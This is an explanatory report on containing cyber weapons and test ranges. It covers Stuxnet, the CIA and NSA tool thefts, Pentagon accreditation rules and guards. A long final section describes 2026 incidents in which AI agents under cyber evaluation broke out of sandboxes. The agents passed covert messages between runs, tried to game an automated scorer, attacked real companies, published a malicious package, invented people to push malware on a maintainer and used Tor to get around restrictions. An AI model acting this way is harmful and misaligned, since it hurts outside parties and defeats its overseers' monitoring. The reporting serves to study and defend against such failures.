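The best-known account of a state testing such a weapon on a government site is about Stuxnet, a worm that sabotaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. It made the machines spin out of control while showing the plant's staff recordings of normal operation.

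In January 2011, the New York Times reported that Israel had tested the Stuxnet worm at Dimona, the heavily guarded complex in the Negev desert that houses its undeclared nuclear weapons programme. According to the Mail & Guardian's *Israel tested worm linked to Iran's atomic woes* (2011), the newspaper's sources were unidentified intelligence and military experts, who said the tests had taken place over the previous two years on centrifuges virtually identical to those at Iran's Natanz plant. An American expert quoted in AFP's *Israel tested Stuxnet on Iran, with US help* (2011) said the worm was effective because "the Israelis tried it out".

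RANE's *The U.S.-Israeli Stuxnet Alliance* (2011), published days after the first Times account, accepted it only on the assumption that its confidential sources were accurate. A second Times account in 2012 also relied on unnamed officials, so it is not fully independent confirmation. Redmond Magazine's *Stuxnet Reportedly Sourced* (2012) summarizes that second account, in which testers used a replica of Natanz with centrifuges that the United States had obtained from Libya.

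According to the same summary, Stuxnet escaped after the attackers had deployed it. A programming error let it spread to an engineer's laptop and then to the outside world, where researchers noticed it in the summer of 2010. ProPublica said it was unclear who made the error, although some US officials blamed the Israelis.

If these accounts are right, the tests showed whether the worm could damage centrifuges. They may not have covered how far it would spread, because testing that would require copies of the laptops and outside networks that engineers used. The error may also have entered the code after the tests. None of these accounts explains how the testers contained the worm.

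### The theft from the CIA

On March 7, 2017, WikiLeaks announced that it had obtained CIA hacking tools, which it called Vault 7. The CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017), an internal review since released in redacted form, called this the largest data loss in the agency's history. The report concluded that an employee had stolen at least 180 gigabytes, and perhaps as much as 34 terabytes, in spring 2016. It could not give a more precise figure because the network did not monitor what its users did.

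The material came from the development network of the CIA's Center for Cyber Intelligence, where programmers wrote and stored the tools. The centre had not compartmented most of its sensitive weapons, so access to each tool was not limited to the people who needed it. Users shared administrator passwords, there were no effective controls on removable drives, and old data stayed available indefinitely. The network was nevertheless accredited and met all the agency's requirements at the time.

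The CIA learned of the theft about a year later, from WikiLeaks. The reviewers wrote that if the thief had given the data to a foreign government that kept it secret, the agency "might still be unaware of the loss".

The "Gold" folder, which held the final versions of the tools, had stronger protection than some other parts of the network. The CIA judged with moderate confidence that WikiLeaks did not have it. WikiLeaks had published material from a less protected store, even though Gold contained newer versions that were easier to use. Gold was also several terabytes, which made it harder to copy. This is some evidence that separate storage helps, but that evidence depends on what WikiLeaks chose to publish, and the folder's size may have protected it as much as its access controls did.

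Prosecutors charged Joshua Schulte, a former CIA programmer, and a jury convicted him in 2022. His lawyers had argued that security was so poor that hundreds of employees and contractors might have had access to the same information, according to ITPro's *CIA Vault 7 leak blamed on "woefully lax" attitude to cyber security*. Shared passwords make this kind of defence easier, because a log can show which account copied a file but not who was using it.

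### The Shadow Brokers

In August 2016, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing and trying to sell tools it said came from the Equation Group, the attackers whose disk-firmware tools Kaspersky had described a year earlier. In April 2017, the Shadow Brokers released EternalBlue, an exploit for a flaw in Microsoft Windows. According to Fortune (December 2017), the NSA had discovered the flaw and built the tool for its own use.

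Others quickly used the leaked tools. By April 25, more than 200,000 machines reportedly had DoublePulsar, a backdoor from the same release, according to the security company mnemonic (2017). On May 12, the WannaCry ransomware used EternalBlue to spread by itself between computers. CyberScoop reported that it reached more than 300,000 machines, and the US government later blamed North Korea. NotPetya followed on June 27. It also used EternalBlue, and Western governments attributed it to Russia's military. *Pandora's box busts open*, a chapter in a Packt book on cyber warfare, puts the losses from the two outbreaks in the billions of dollars.

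The damage could have been worse without a warning from the NSA. Fortune (May 2017) reported that the agency told Microsoft about the flaw after learning of the theft, and Microsoft released a patch in March, a month before the leak. WannaCry spread among computers whose owners had not installed the patch.

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, compared the theft to somebody stealing Tomahawk missiles from the US military, according to IBTimes UK's *Did the NSA know it was hacked?*. The comparison conveys the danger to bystanders, but an inventory would not reveal a stolen exploit as it would a stolen missile, because the thief takes a copy and leaves the original in place. An agency that discovers the theft can, however, make the exploit much less useful by warning the software's maker, an option it would not have with a missile.

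How the Shadow Brokers got the tools remains unclear. Schneier wrote "we don't know" in his 2017 essay *Who Are the Shadow Brokers?*, and no official explanation seems to have followed. The group referred to a lost "Windows Ops Disk" from 2013, which CyberScoop took to mean a USB drive of hacking tools. If so, someone may have lost or copied a set of tools that operators had put together for use.

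### Rules that these losses support

The CIA reviewers recommended separating the people, knowledge and tools involved in offensive work, and strictly limiting access to those who needed it. The CIA case also supports more specific rules, but the Shadow Brokers case mainly shows how much damage a failure can do, because nobody knows how the NSA's tools got out.

| Rule | Why the cases support it | What can still go wrong |
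|---|---|---|
| Keep an inventory of every tool, copy and holder | The CIA could not establish how much it had lost | A secret copy will not be on the list |
| Divide tools into compartments | One CIA employee could take material from much of the development network | People inside a compartment can steal what is in it |
| Require two people to open the store | Shared passwords at the CIA let one person act with an administrator's powers | The two can work together, or one can approve without looking |
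| Log every access under a personal account | The CIA learned of the theft a year late | A log prevents nothing unless somebody reads it in time |
| Limit copies and removable drives | The CIA had no effective controls on drives and kept old data available | Somebody who understands the flaw can rebuild the tool |

An agency can adopt such rules without carrying them out. After Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, took about 1.5 million documents, the NSA began 40 security measures. The Department of Defense Inspector General examined seven of them in an audit dated August 2016, the month the Shadow Brokers appeared, and found two effective, two partly in place and three ineffective. The NSA had introduced two-person access to its machine rooms, but auditors found unlocked equipment racks at three of the four sites they visited.

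The NSA also did not know, before the Snowden breach, how many staff could use removable media to move data on and off its systems, because it kept the list by hand in a file that had become corrupted. The agency then made everyone reapply for that access, declared the measure complete, and approved more and more people over the following year. The audit covered the NSA's networks in general, so it doesn't show how the agency stored its attack tools.

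Contractors also hold weapons-grade tools. Peter Williams, a manager at a US defense contractor that CyberScoop identified as L3Harris's Trenchant unit, stole eight exploit components over three years and sold them to a Russian broker. The components were meant only for the US government and selected allies. A judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison in February 2026, according to the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. Compartments give limited protection against a senior manager, who can often justify access to many of them. Two-person access and logs reviewed by a different team are more likely to catch a manager who steals.

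Tight compartments limit testers' access to the people and intelligence they need, and the Pentagon's testers were already asking for more access. A reasonable compromise is to admit testers to the compartment for one tool and one event, and to remove their access when the event ends.

The cases also support preparing for a loss. The CIA's centre had no measures ready to limit the damage if its tools became public. For each tool, an agency could keep a draft warning to the maker of the software it exploits, with enough detail to write a patch. Sending the warning would end the tool's useful life, so officials will hesitate unless they are confident that a theft has occurred, which requires good logs.

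### Counting the copies on a range

Ordinary procedures on a range create copies of a tool, which makes copies harder to limit. Suppose a customer brings a secret tool on one disc, and staff install it on five virtual machines. During the test, they save four snapshots of each machine and record the network traffic, which captures the tool as it crosses the network. The disc, the five running machines, the 20 snapshots and the recording make 27 copies, and backups of the shared storage would add more.

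Staff can avoid most of these copies by taking one snapshot of each machine before the tool arrives and reinstalling the tool from the disc for each run. The recording should carry the same classification and compartment as the tool itself. At the end of the event, the customer's representative and a range staff member can check each copy against the inventory, return the disc, and confirm that sanitization has covered the rest.

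No public document shows whether the National Cyber Range does anything like this. Its managers have advertised tests of offensive tools, but they have not published how staff store a customer's weapon, who may copy it, or how they account for the copies. DOT&E cites a Pentagon instruction on testing such tools, O-3600.03, but the "O" means that the Pentagon does not release it to the public.

### Why there are no publicly known escapes

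The known harm from the CIA's and NSA's tools came from their theft, and no public account traces it to malware escaping from a range. Range containment may work, or its failures may stay secret. The two thefts are poor evidence either way, because the CIA's tools were stolen from a development network, which did not test a range's boundaries, and the source of the NSA's stolen tools is unknown.

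The public also learned of both thefts because somebody published the tools. Usually nobody would publish code that escaped from a range, so the escape could go unnoticed or stay classified, as could an infection passed between events.

A worm would be harder to hide, because security companies would probably find one that spread widely, as they found Stuxnet, though they might not trace it to a range. No worm has been publicly linked to a range, which is modest evidence that no range has released one that spread widely.

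A lack of publicly known escapes proves little about how often they happen. If each test has a probability *p* of an escape and a fraction *d* of escapes become public, the chance of hearing about none in *n* independent tests is (1 − *pd*)ⁿ. If there had been 100 tests and every escape became public, hearing of none would rule out, with 95 percent confidence, an escape rate above about 3 percent per test. If only one escape in ten became public, the same record would be compatible with a rate of almost 30 percent. The real values of *n* and *d* are unknown.

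Range operators could narrow this uncertainty by publishing how many events used live weapons, and in how many of those events staff found code or traffic outside the enclave. They could publish both figures without identifying any tool or its target.

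## How is a range approved for classified work?

Customers who bring a secret tool to a range can seldom inspect the range's boundaries, so they rely on its accreditation. Accreditation means that a responsible official has examined evidence about the range's security and accepted the remaining risk. In its current rules, the Pentagon calls this decision an authorization for a computer system, though people still speak of accrediting a secure room. A range may need several approvals, because separate rules cover its computers, its building and any guard between its networks.

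| What needs approval | Main rule | What officials examine |
|---|---|---|
| A military computer system | Department of Defense Instruction 8510.01 | The system's safeguards and the risk they leave |
| A system holding Sensitive Compartmented Information | Intelligence Community Directive 503 | Much the same, under the Director of National Intelligence |
| The room where people handle that information | Intelligence Community Directive 705 | Walls, doors, alarms, sound and stray signals |
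| A cross-domain guard | Department of Defense Instruction 8540.01 | The guard's design, installation and resistance to attack |

### From a category to a signature

The Department of Defense's *Risk Management Framework for DoD Systems* (2022), the latest edition of Instruction 8510.01, has seven steps: prepare, categorize, select, implement, assess, authorize and monitor. During preparation, an official decides where the system begins and ends. At a range, that means deciding whether the approval covers customers' equipment and the links to other sites.

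Staff then categorize the system by estimating the harm if it lost confidentiality (outsiders read its data), integrity (someone altered the data) or availability (it stopped working). They rate each as low, moderate or high, and the ratings determine a starting list of controls, which are safeguards such as a locked door, an encrypted link or a rule that two people must approve a change.

The list of security controls needs a lot of adjustment for a range. Military computers normally need current security patches and antivirus software, but the machines in a test enclave often have to be vulnerable so that testers can see what an attack does. Staff therefore have to leave some controls out of the enclave and compensate with stronger ones at its boundary.

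Once the controls are in place, an assessor checks whether they work as intended. The system's owner fixes the problems it can and writes a repair plan with deadlines for the rest. An authorizing official reviews the security plan, the assessor's report and the repair plan. The official then approves the system, approves it with conditions, allows only testing, or refuses. This official must be a government employee with relevant expertise, so a contractor that runs a range cannot accept the risk on the government's behalf. After approval, staff monitor the system and report changes that might affect the decision.

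The rules differ for compartmented intelligence. The Department of Defense's 2014 edition of the instruction covered systems used for testing, including those run by contractors, but left the protection of this intelligence to the Director of National Intelligence. Directive 503, first issued in 2008, moved the intelligence agencies to a similar risk-based process. Owl Cyber Defense's *Cross Domain Solution Assessment & Authorization*, a guide from a company that makes guards, describes the directive as one of a series of intelligence rules that developed alongside the military's. A range that runs both Secret and compartmented events may therefore answer to two sets of officials.

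### What changed in 2025

In September 2025, the Department of War (2025), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, announced a Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct. The department criticized the older framework for relying on static checklists and "snapshot in time" assessments. MeriTalk's *DoD Unveils New Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct* reported that the new construct replaces that framework.

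The Pentagon's own chart in *Cyber Security Risk Management Construct* shows more continuity, since each of the five new phases carries the names of one or more old steps. The design phase covers preparing, categorizing and selecting, while the build, test, onboard and operations phases correspond to implementing, assessing, authorizing and monitoring, respectively. *Understanding the DoD's New Cyber Security Risk Management Construct (CSRMC)* (Price, 2025) argues that NIST's guidance for the old framework already contained the key to making the construct work. The Department of Defense's 2022 instruction still seems to be the current edition.

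The main change is that, after approval, systems are to send data continuously to a central monitoring service, and a watch officer can decide to disconnect one that poses a high risk. This suits an office network better than a cyber range. A range produces signs of attack whenever it is working properly, so the monitoring software would have to distinguish an intended infection from an escape. The monitoring feed would also give malware another path out of the range.

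The chart also includes penetration testing for high-risk systems, which could be more useful to ranges, but it does not define "high-risk". No public account seems to describe a range approved under the new construct.

### Permission to operate and permission to test

An authorization to operate lets an organization use a system for its real purpose, while an interim authorization to test lets it use the system only for testing. Under the U.S. Army's *Amplifying Guidance for an Interim Authorization to Test* (2024), officials may grant an interim authorization only if a test needs live data or an operational environment, meaning a network that people use for real work. The authorization ends with the test and can last no more than 18 months.

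Suppose an Army team has written software for planning supply convoys and wants to try it on a working headquarters network. An assessor reports on its security, and the authorizing official decides whether the test may go ahead. The authorizing official also notifies the person responsible for the network, who may add conditions. Even if the test goes well, the convoy planners cannot rely on the software until it has an authorization to operate.

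The Army wrote the guidance because confusion over these responsibilities had delayed tests. The Institute for Defense Analyses found that a Pentagon directive on urgent needs did not specifically address whether leaders should speed up either kind of authorization.

A range needs an authorization to operate, even though it exists for testing, because its work continues after any one test ends. Its customers' systems may need neither an authorization to operate nor an interim one. The Army's conditions for an interim authorization do not seem to apply to a replica network filled with invented data, because it is not an operational environment and contains no live data. The convoy team could probably test an early version of its software there under the range's own approval, before the software was safe enough for a real network.

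### Approving a network that changes every week

Approval is harder when the system keeps changing. According to Christensen, equipment changes rapidly on cyber ranges but slowly on traditional weapons ranges. By 2016, the National Cyber Range was running more than fifty events a year, which meant building about one new network a week.

The Department of Defense's 2022 instruction requires staff to update their risk work after any significant modification to a system. If every new test network counted as significant, the review could easily take longer than the event, but if none did, the range could change a great deal without anyone reconsidering the decision to approve it.

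Officials can approve the system that builds, separates and cleans the networks, along with limits on what it may build. The National Cyber Range seems to have worked this way, since customers could attach their own "black boxes" without the range needing to renew its accreditation. This is reasonable only if the original approval assumed that anything inside an enclave might be hostile.

Rosenstein and Corvese designed the Johns Hopkins prototype partly to be easy to accredit. Its range control system could change the range only through fixed templates, so reviewers could examine those templates instead of every network the range might produce. The system also had to survive a serious failure without weakening the isolation between tests.

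Approving the machinery saves a lot of work, but it relies on evidence from a sample of networks. An assessor who examines ten test networks may miss a fault that appears only when a network includes an unusual device. The machinery also changes, and when the National Cyber Range underwent a security reassessment in 2016, its customers had to wait or go elsewhere.

Events that span several sites are harder to approve because each site may have its own authorizing official. Pentagon policy encourages reciprocity, in which officials save time by accepting each other's assessments instead of repeating them. But if an assessor at one site overlooks a way for malicious code to escape, officials at the other sites may accept the same mistake.

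### Secure rooms in Orlando and Charleston

Directive 705 requires people to handle compartmented intelligence in an accredited room or building called a Sensitive Compartmented Information Facility, or SCIF. The directive's standards cover walls, doors, locks, alarms, and measures to keep outsiders from overhearing conversations or intercepting electronic signals. The Defense Intelligence Agency accredits most of the Defense Department's SCIFs.

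The agency's accreditation of the Orlando range covered compartmented work, and in 2015 Christensen described the building as a fully accredited SCIF supported by an unclassified centre. Accrediting a room does not by itself show that the computers inside are secure, since a well-built room can contain a badly protected network.

Orlando also had a Faraday cage for classified tests of phones, tablets and other wireless devices, according to *National Cyber Range*, an archived official page. A Faraday cage is an enclosure of conducting material that blocks radio signals. Without it, a phone under test might connect to a public network outside the building.

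The Charleston site has 10,500 square feet, divided in half. Ward describes one half as an open Secret area for the staff who plan and coordinate events, and the other as a SCIF where the events run. Planners can therefore do much of their work without entering the SCIF, and fewer people need to be near the most secret tools.

The division also helps contain the malware, because the planners' office computers are in a different area. But staff still have to carry test designs into the SCIF and bring some results out, so malware could leave on a disc.

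The public statements about the Defense Intelligence Agency's accreditation were made when the range was a single site in Orlando. They do not show who accredited Charleston or the other new sites, or on what evidence.

### Guards and "Raise the Bar"

Cross-domain guards get closer scrutiny than most equipment. A fault in a guard can expose a network whose own administrators did everything right. Under the Department of Defense's *Cross Domain (CD) Policy* (2015), guards "must always be independently evaluated", in up to three ways:

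- A certified laboratory checks the guard's security functions and settings. It does this for new guards and for significant changes to existing ones.
- The NSA carries out or oversees penetration testing of new guards and new versions to find unknown flaws.
- Assessors examine the guard where it will be used, and a red team may attack it there if officials require it.

Engineers must deal with every high-risk problem found in the laboratory and penetration tests before the site assessment begins. The guard then needs two approvals. The official responsible for the local system accepts the risk to that system, and a Pentagon-wide committee, or a group acting for it, accepts the risk to everyone else. The second approval lasts up to three years.

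Raise the Bar is the NSA's programme for strengthening these guards. An NSA office writes the requirements and oversees the testing, according to NSA's *National Cross Domain Strategy & Management Office*. Adam's *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions (CDS)* explains that the office updates the requirements every year to address new threats and weaknesses. It adds that the Pentagon normally allows only guards on an approved list. Building a new guard can take two to five years and cost millions of dollars. The Air Force Research Laboratory's announcement *X-ARBITOR* describes months of laboratory assessment before a guard of that name joined the list.

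This process is hard to apply to a range that changes every week. The Pentagon's policy calls for a new laboratory assessment when a guard needs a new type of filter, so a customer whose results use an unfamiliar format could wait a long time unless staff convert the results to an approved format. Adam notes that guards connected to compartmented networks may follow a different approval process.

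### What accreditation proves

Accreditation does not show that a range is secure. The CIA's development network was accredited when an employee stole the agency's hacking tools from it. At the time, users shared administrator passwords, and the network had no effective controls on removable drives.

That case involved a theft of secrets, which accreditation is chiefly meant to prevent. Accreditation is weaker evidence of containment, partly because officials categorize a system only by the harm that would follow if the system itself lost confidentiality, integrity or availability. That includes harm to other organizations and the nation.

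A small unclassified range that holds a well-known criminal worm could be rated low for confidentiality, because many security companies already have copies of the worm. It could also be rated low for integrity and availability, because staff can rebuild the network and nobody depends on it for daily work. The range would then start with the shortest list of controls, even though the worm could shut down a hospital if it escaped. A careful official would notice this and add controls, as the process allows, but the ratings alone would not prompt the official to do so.

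Many standard controls are designed to keep an attacker out of a system. On a range, the attacker starts inside, with permission, and may control every machine in an enclave. An assessment that confirms strong passwords and secure door locks does little to show whether that attacker could get out.

Defenders of accreditation can reply that the same controls prevent leaks and contain malware. Code is a kind of data, so a boundary that lets no data through also stops malware. The Faraday cage in Orlando blocks a wireless leak and a wireless worm equally well. The strict rules against leaks that a range must meet to be accredited for compartmented intelligence should close most of the paths malware could use.

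This reply is strong where no data may cross a boundary, but weaker where some may. A reviewer looking for secrets could approve an unclassified file that contains a criminal worm, because the worm isn't secret. Guards reduce this risk by also checking for harmful content, and Adam lists fewer malware infections from removable drives as one reason to use them. But these checks can miss new malware, which many ranges exist to test.

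The strength of a range's outward boundary can depend on how secret its tests are. The Orlando range probably has a strong one because it must protect classified information. An unclassified range with equally dangerous code may not, and its accreditation would not show this unless the assessors had checked.

### A test that would settle the question

Penetration testing of guards is the closest these approvals come to a direct test of containment. A range could test its whole boundary the same way. An independent team would start with full control of every machine in one enclave and a copy of the range's design. It would then try to get a harmless file containing only a random number to a monitored machine outside the range, a neighbouring enclave, a server that staff had cleaned for the next event, or the range control system.

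The team should attack enclaves chosen at random from the normal schedule, because staff might otherwise prepare one network especially well for the test. If a customer's event is too sensitive, the team should attack a copy. The test should also include deliberate mistakes, such as one wrongly connected port, to see whether the range's own checks catch them before the team does. Staff would need to repeat the exercise after any major change to the control system, the cleaning tools or the shared storage.

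At a site that can host eight events at once, two four-week tests a year would use about 2 percent of the available time. Finding skilled enough people would probably be harder than finding the time, because a weak team's failure to escape proves very little.

Even if 20 independent attempts all failed, the true chance of success per attempt could be as high as 14 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Repeated attempts by the same team on similar networks would provide less assurance, since the team would probably miss the same flaw each time. But the operators would have a measured result for a stated level of skill and effort, which no public account of the National Cyber Range's accreditation provides.

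## What went wrong when AI agents were tested in 2026?

In 2026, AI agents on several commercial and government test networks reached the real internet and attacked outsiders. The operators had not planned to test their containment, but these incidents exposed weaknesses in it. Some of them published detailed accounts.

The agents were taking cybersecurity evaluations, which developers use to measure how well a model can attack computers before deciding how to release it. In capture the flag, a common format, the agent has to break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag, as proof. Developers want to see the model's full ability, so they usually switch off the classifiers, separate filters that block dangerous requests from ordinary users. The network around the agent then has to contain whatever the agent does, just as a range has to contain live malware.

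### OpenAI and Hugging Face

The most serious incident began at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, and spread to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other organizations. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent is given a piece of software with a specified weakness and must produce a working attack on it.

According to a technical report by OpenAI, each agent ran in its own sandbox, a restricted computing environment separate from the internet and the company's other systems. The agents still needed software packages, so OpenAI let them reach an internal service that fetched packages from public stores and kept copies. Many agents logged in to this service with the same credentials.

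The agents could reach the package service, which could reach the internet. OpenAI relied on the service to pass on only packages. Separate agents could also leave traces in it for one another, as they could in a package repository shared by several enclaves on a range.

The first signs of trouble came more than ten weeks before OpenAI told the public:

| Date | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
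|---|---|---|
| May 8 | An agent in a training run tried to reach the internet through the package service and failed | No response described |
| May 12–13 | Agents in separate runs began leaving one another notes in the service | No response described |
| May 26 | Agents got internet access through the service | Around this time, an internal team saw the notes and some of the forbidden internet access |
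| June 26–27 | Agents took administrator control of the service | Staff investigated an alert and let the run continue |
| July 4–7 | Heavy activity by agents made the service crash | Staff took it offline, closed the routes they had found, and resumed cyber tests on July 7 |
| July 8–13 | Agents reached the internet again and broke into Hugging Face | No alert |
| July 19–21 | Agents took control of part of OpenAI's research infrastructure | Staff investigated an alert, stopped the test, found the link to Hugging Face and disclosed it |

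The May incidents happened during ordinary training tasks that OpenAI had accidentally made impossible. One agent could not reach the linked documents it needed to complete a spreadsheet, and another could not reach a protein database it needed for its task.

The clearest missed opportunity came on June 27, when a monitoring tool detected something probing machines across the research environment. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and found that its agents were using the package service as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network. The staff on call advised that the run did not need to stop, and the agents kept control of the service for another week. The agents were attacking machines outside the exercise, but an alert of this kind may be easy to discount during a cyber test because agents are supposed to be attacking something.

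On July 5, responders discovered how much control the agents had. They shut down the affected service, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the flaws they knew about. Staff on call in June had seen the message board, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not realize that agents in separate runs had been communicating. Testing resumed two days later with the same setup, repaired. Within a day or so, agents had found another unknown flaw in the package service and another way to leave messages in it.

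### The effect on Hugging Face

Between July 10 and July 13, the agents gained increasing access to Hugging Face's systems by using login details they found on the public internet and exploiting flaws in those systems. They ran their own code on 41 of the company's production workers, the processes that handle datasets for its users. They took credentials and a limited amount of internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also changed one private repository, but the change never reached Hugging Face's live software.

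The agents had administrator-level access to several groups of servers less than 13 hours after first running code on a single worker. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. OpenAI (2026) also found that the agents had used four accounts on four other services, two of them only to read data. OpenAI said the incident did not affect its own customers' data.

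Hugging Face detected the intrusion first and announced it on July 16. The next day, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI got its own alert on July 19, about unusual activity inside its research environment. A day later, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and the two companies realized they were investigating the same attack. OpenAI had identified its own agents as the attackers a week after the intrusion ended.

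Hugging Face announced the break-in and contacted the FBI before OpenAI knew that it was responsible, so it is hard to believe that the incident was a stunt to show off a powerful model. Some commentators had wondered whether incidents like this were stunts, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

OpenAI's first public statement, on July 21, called the test environment "highly isolated". That description is hard to accept because, according to the later technical report, agents had already reached the internet through the package service in May.

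### Four boundaries at one company

*Outward* and *sideways* failures both contributed to the Hugging Face attack. Two staff members from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, wrote an outside review, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had used the main message board to send more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of those agents joined the attack.

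The boundary between runs was weak from the start. METR's investigators understood that the package service was not explicitly designed to keep its users' activity separate. Agents could post to the July message board using only the permissions they needed to install packages. Crossing the outward boundary required a break-in, but agents could communicate between runs just by using an ordinary feature in an unexpected way.

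The boundary between the agents and the systems that ran the tests also failed. On July 19, agents gained administrator control of the software that managed a group of OpenAI's servers. This software was the company's nearest equivalent to a range control system. The agents set up new connections that could have exposed part of the internal infrastructure to the internet. Responders later removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created.

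In a separate run that day, agents from a different model found secret keys and code that earlier agents had left in the package service's storage, and used them to regain administrator access. A new sandbox for each run could not prevent this, because the package service was outside the sandbox. OpenAI says its agents' activity against its own infrastructure did not contribute to the Hugging Face attack.

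METR's team spent six days at OpenAI and focused on the period from July 7 to July 13. It did not examine the May incidents, the later attack on OpenAI's infrastructure, or the company's response. OpenAI is therefore the main source for those events, although it hired the security company CrowdStrike to help check its key findings. METR's team also had to delegate much of its reading to AI agents, which it described as often unreliable, so its counts are approximate.

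The two investigations differ on the agents' aim. OpenAI describes them as looking for solutions to copy. METR concludes that they mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked, so they could get a passing mark on tasks they could not solve. Both organizations link the attack to impossible tasks. ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 (22 percent) that no model had ever solved, but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from that group.

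### Anthropic, Irregular and an open connection

Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic began searching its own past evaluations for similar behaviour. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 runs in which its Claude models might have had internet access. The review found three incidents, across six runs, in which a model had broken into a real organization's systems.

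All three happened in capture-the-flag tests built by Irregular, a security company that Anthropic hired. The test machines were supposed to have no internet connection, and Anthropic told the models in its prompt that the environment was a simulation without internet access. But the machines were online because of what Anthropic called a misunderstanding between the two companies, so the models could reach the internet without breaking out of the test environment.

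The incidents were different in other ways:

- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose website had the same name as the fictional target. It took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data.
- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public store for software written in the Python language. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company that scans new packages, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure.
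- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

In the first incident, an invented name matched a real one and led the agent to a stranger once the network was online. An imitation internet that uses real addresses poses a similar danger.

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on July 23, the day the review began. The next day it identified the three incidents, the earliest of which dated from April. On July 27 it notified Irregular and tried to contact the affected organizations. It reached two of the three, and neither had noticed the intrusion. Nobody had checked every internet path before the tests or watched the logs during them, and Anthropic acknowledged that either step might have revealed the problem sooner.

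### The incident that the first search missed

The review was incomplete. Anthropic said in a later assessment that the AI agent it used to search for relevant transcripts, the records of what each model wrote and did, had missed a set of runs that were also online. Staff found these runs in August while collecting material for METR, and discovered a fourth incident among them. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems about seven months earlier, in January 2026.

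Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to cybersecurity. A first pass flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude then reviewed. This wider search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. It was much more thorough than the earlier search, but it still relied mainly on automated review, and on transcripts rather than a complete record of traffic crossing the boundary.

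The later assessment adds that Opus 4.7 downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. It also revises the account of blame that Anthropic gave in July, when it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a problem with the models, because the prompt had given the models false information. Anthropic's researchers then restarted Mythos 5 from points in its transcript and edited the evidence to make it clearer that the systems were real. The model still took offensive actions, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

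The research model may also have stopped by chance. When Anthropic reran that part of the test, the model continued its attack most of the time. An accurate prompt might have helped, particularly with Opus 4.7, which attacked less often when researchers added clues that it lacked permission. But these experiments suggest that the false statement in the prompt doesn't explain everything the models did.

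Anthropic still believes the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been offline. This is almost certainly right, since the models needed an internet connection to reach their victims. METR has agreed to investigate all four incidents, with access to Anthropic's staff and transcripts.

### The UK AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a British government body that tests models from several developers. Its *Incident Report* says that AISI deliberately gave agents access to the open internet so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. AISI also disabled the developers' classifiers.

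AISI tested seven models in 122 runs to compare two of its cyber ranges, one established and one new. Virtual machines separated the agents from the rest of AISI's systems, but no network control confined them to the range. Only instructions set the limits of the exercise. According to OpenAI (2026), whose GPT-5.6 Sol was among the models, the prompt named the networks agents could attack and several systems they could not, but it did not explain what they could do on the internet.

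From July 25 to July 28, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Seventeen came from Mythos 5 and two from GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent running Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to an open-source project, apparently because it mistakenly believed the project was connected to the range. It invented several people to win the maintainer's trust and sent messages intended to get people or their AI coding tools to run harmful code.

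SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* reports that Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, stopped the attack. He publicly warned that the proposed change contained malware. The agent argued with him and used a second account to pose as an independent reviewer. Demir told Reuters that he began to doubt himself, but he ran the code in an isolated environment and confirmed that it was malicious. The project's maintainer rejected the change.

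On the morning of July 28, AISI's security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff ended all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour, but the activity had begun three days earlier. The agent had used Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub, the website that hosted the project. If it had used only ordinary web connections, the general monitoring might not have detected the activity.

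AISI found no harm in the outside world, but acknowledged that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance. The tests also gave little evidence that the virtual machines could contain the agents, because no agent tried to break out. The agents had little reason to try, since they already had internet access.

Open internet access also weakened the separation between runs, because agents could have communicated through an outside website even if AISI had kept its sandboxes perfectly separate. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with others on the same challenge. It also left accounts and files that later agents found and used. An agent running GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that another developer's agent had left in public.

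Some tasks were harder than AISI intended. Staff had mistakenly given agents on the new range the prompt for the easier range, which suggested that no solution existed within the rules. This may have encouraged some agents to look for solutions outside the rules, but others did the same with the correct instructions.

About 8 percent of AISI's runs (ten of 122) included at least one unsanctioned action. For Mythos 5, the rate was 21 percent (nine of 43). Anthropic's rate was far lower, at six runs in 141,006, but that total includes every run that might have been online, and many probably weren't. AISI's figure is a better guide to what happens when agents have internet access, though it covers only a few models on two difficult ranges.

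AISI wrote that it had not expected behaviour this extensive and severe. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, found attacks on real targets "entirely unsurprising" when the agents had internet access and no classifiers. The attacks do seem predictable in hindsight. It was less predictable that agents would invent fake people to pressure a volunteer, and AISI said it had never seen agents target real people in this way.

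### Reports about Meta, Moonshot and others

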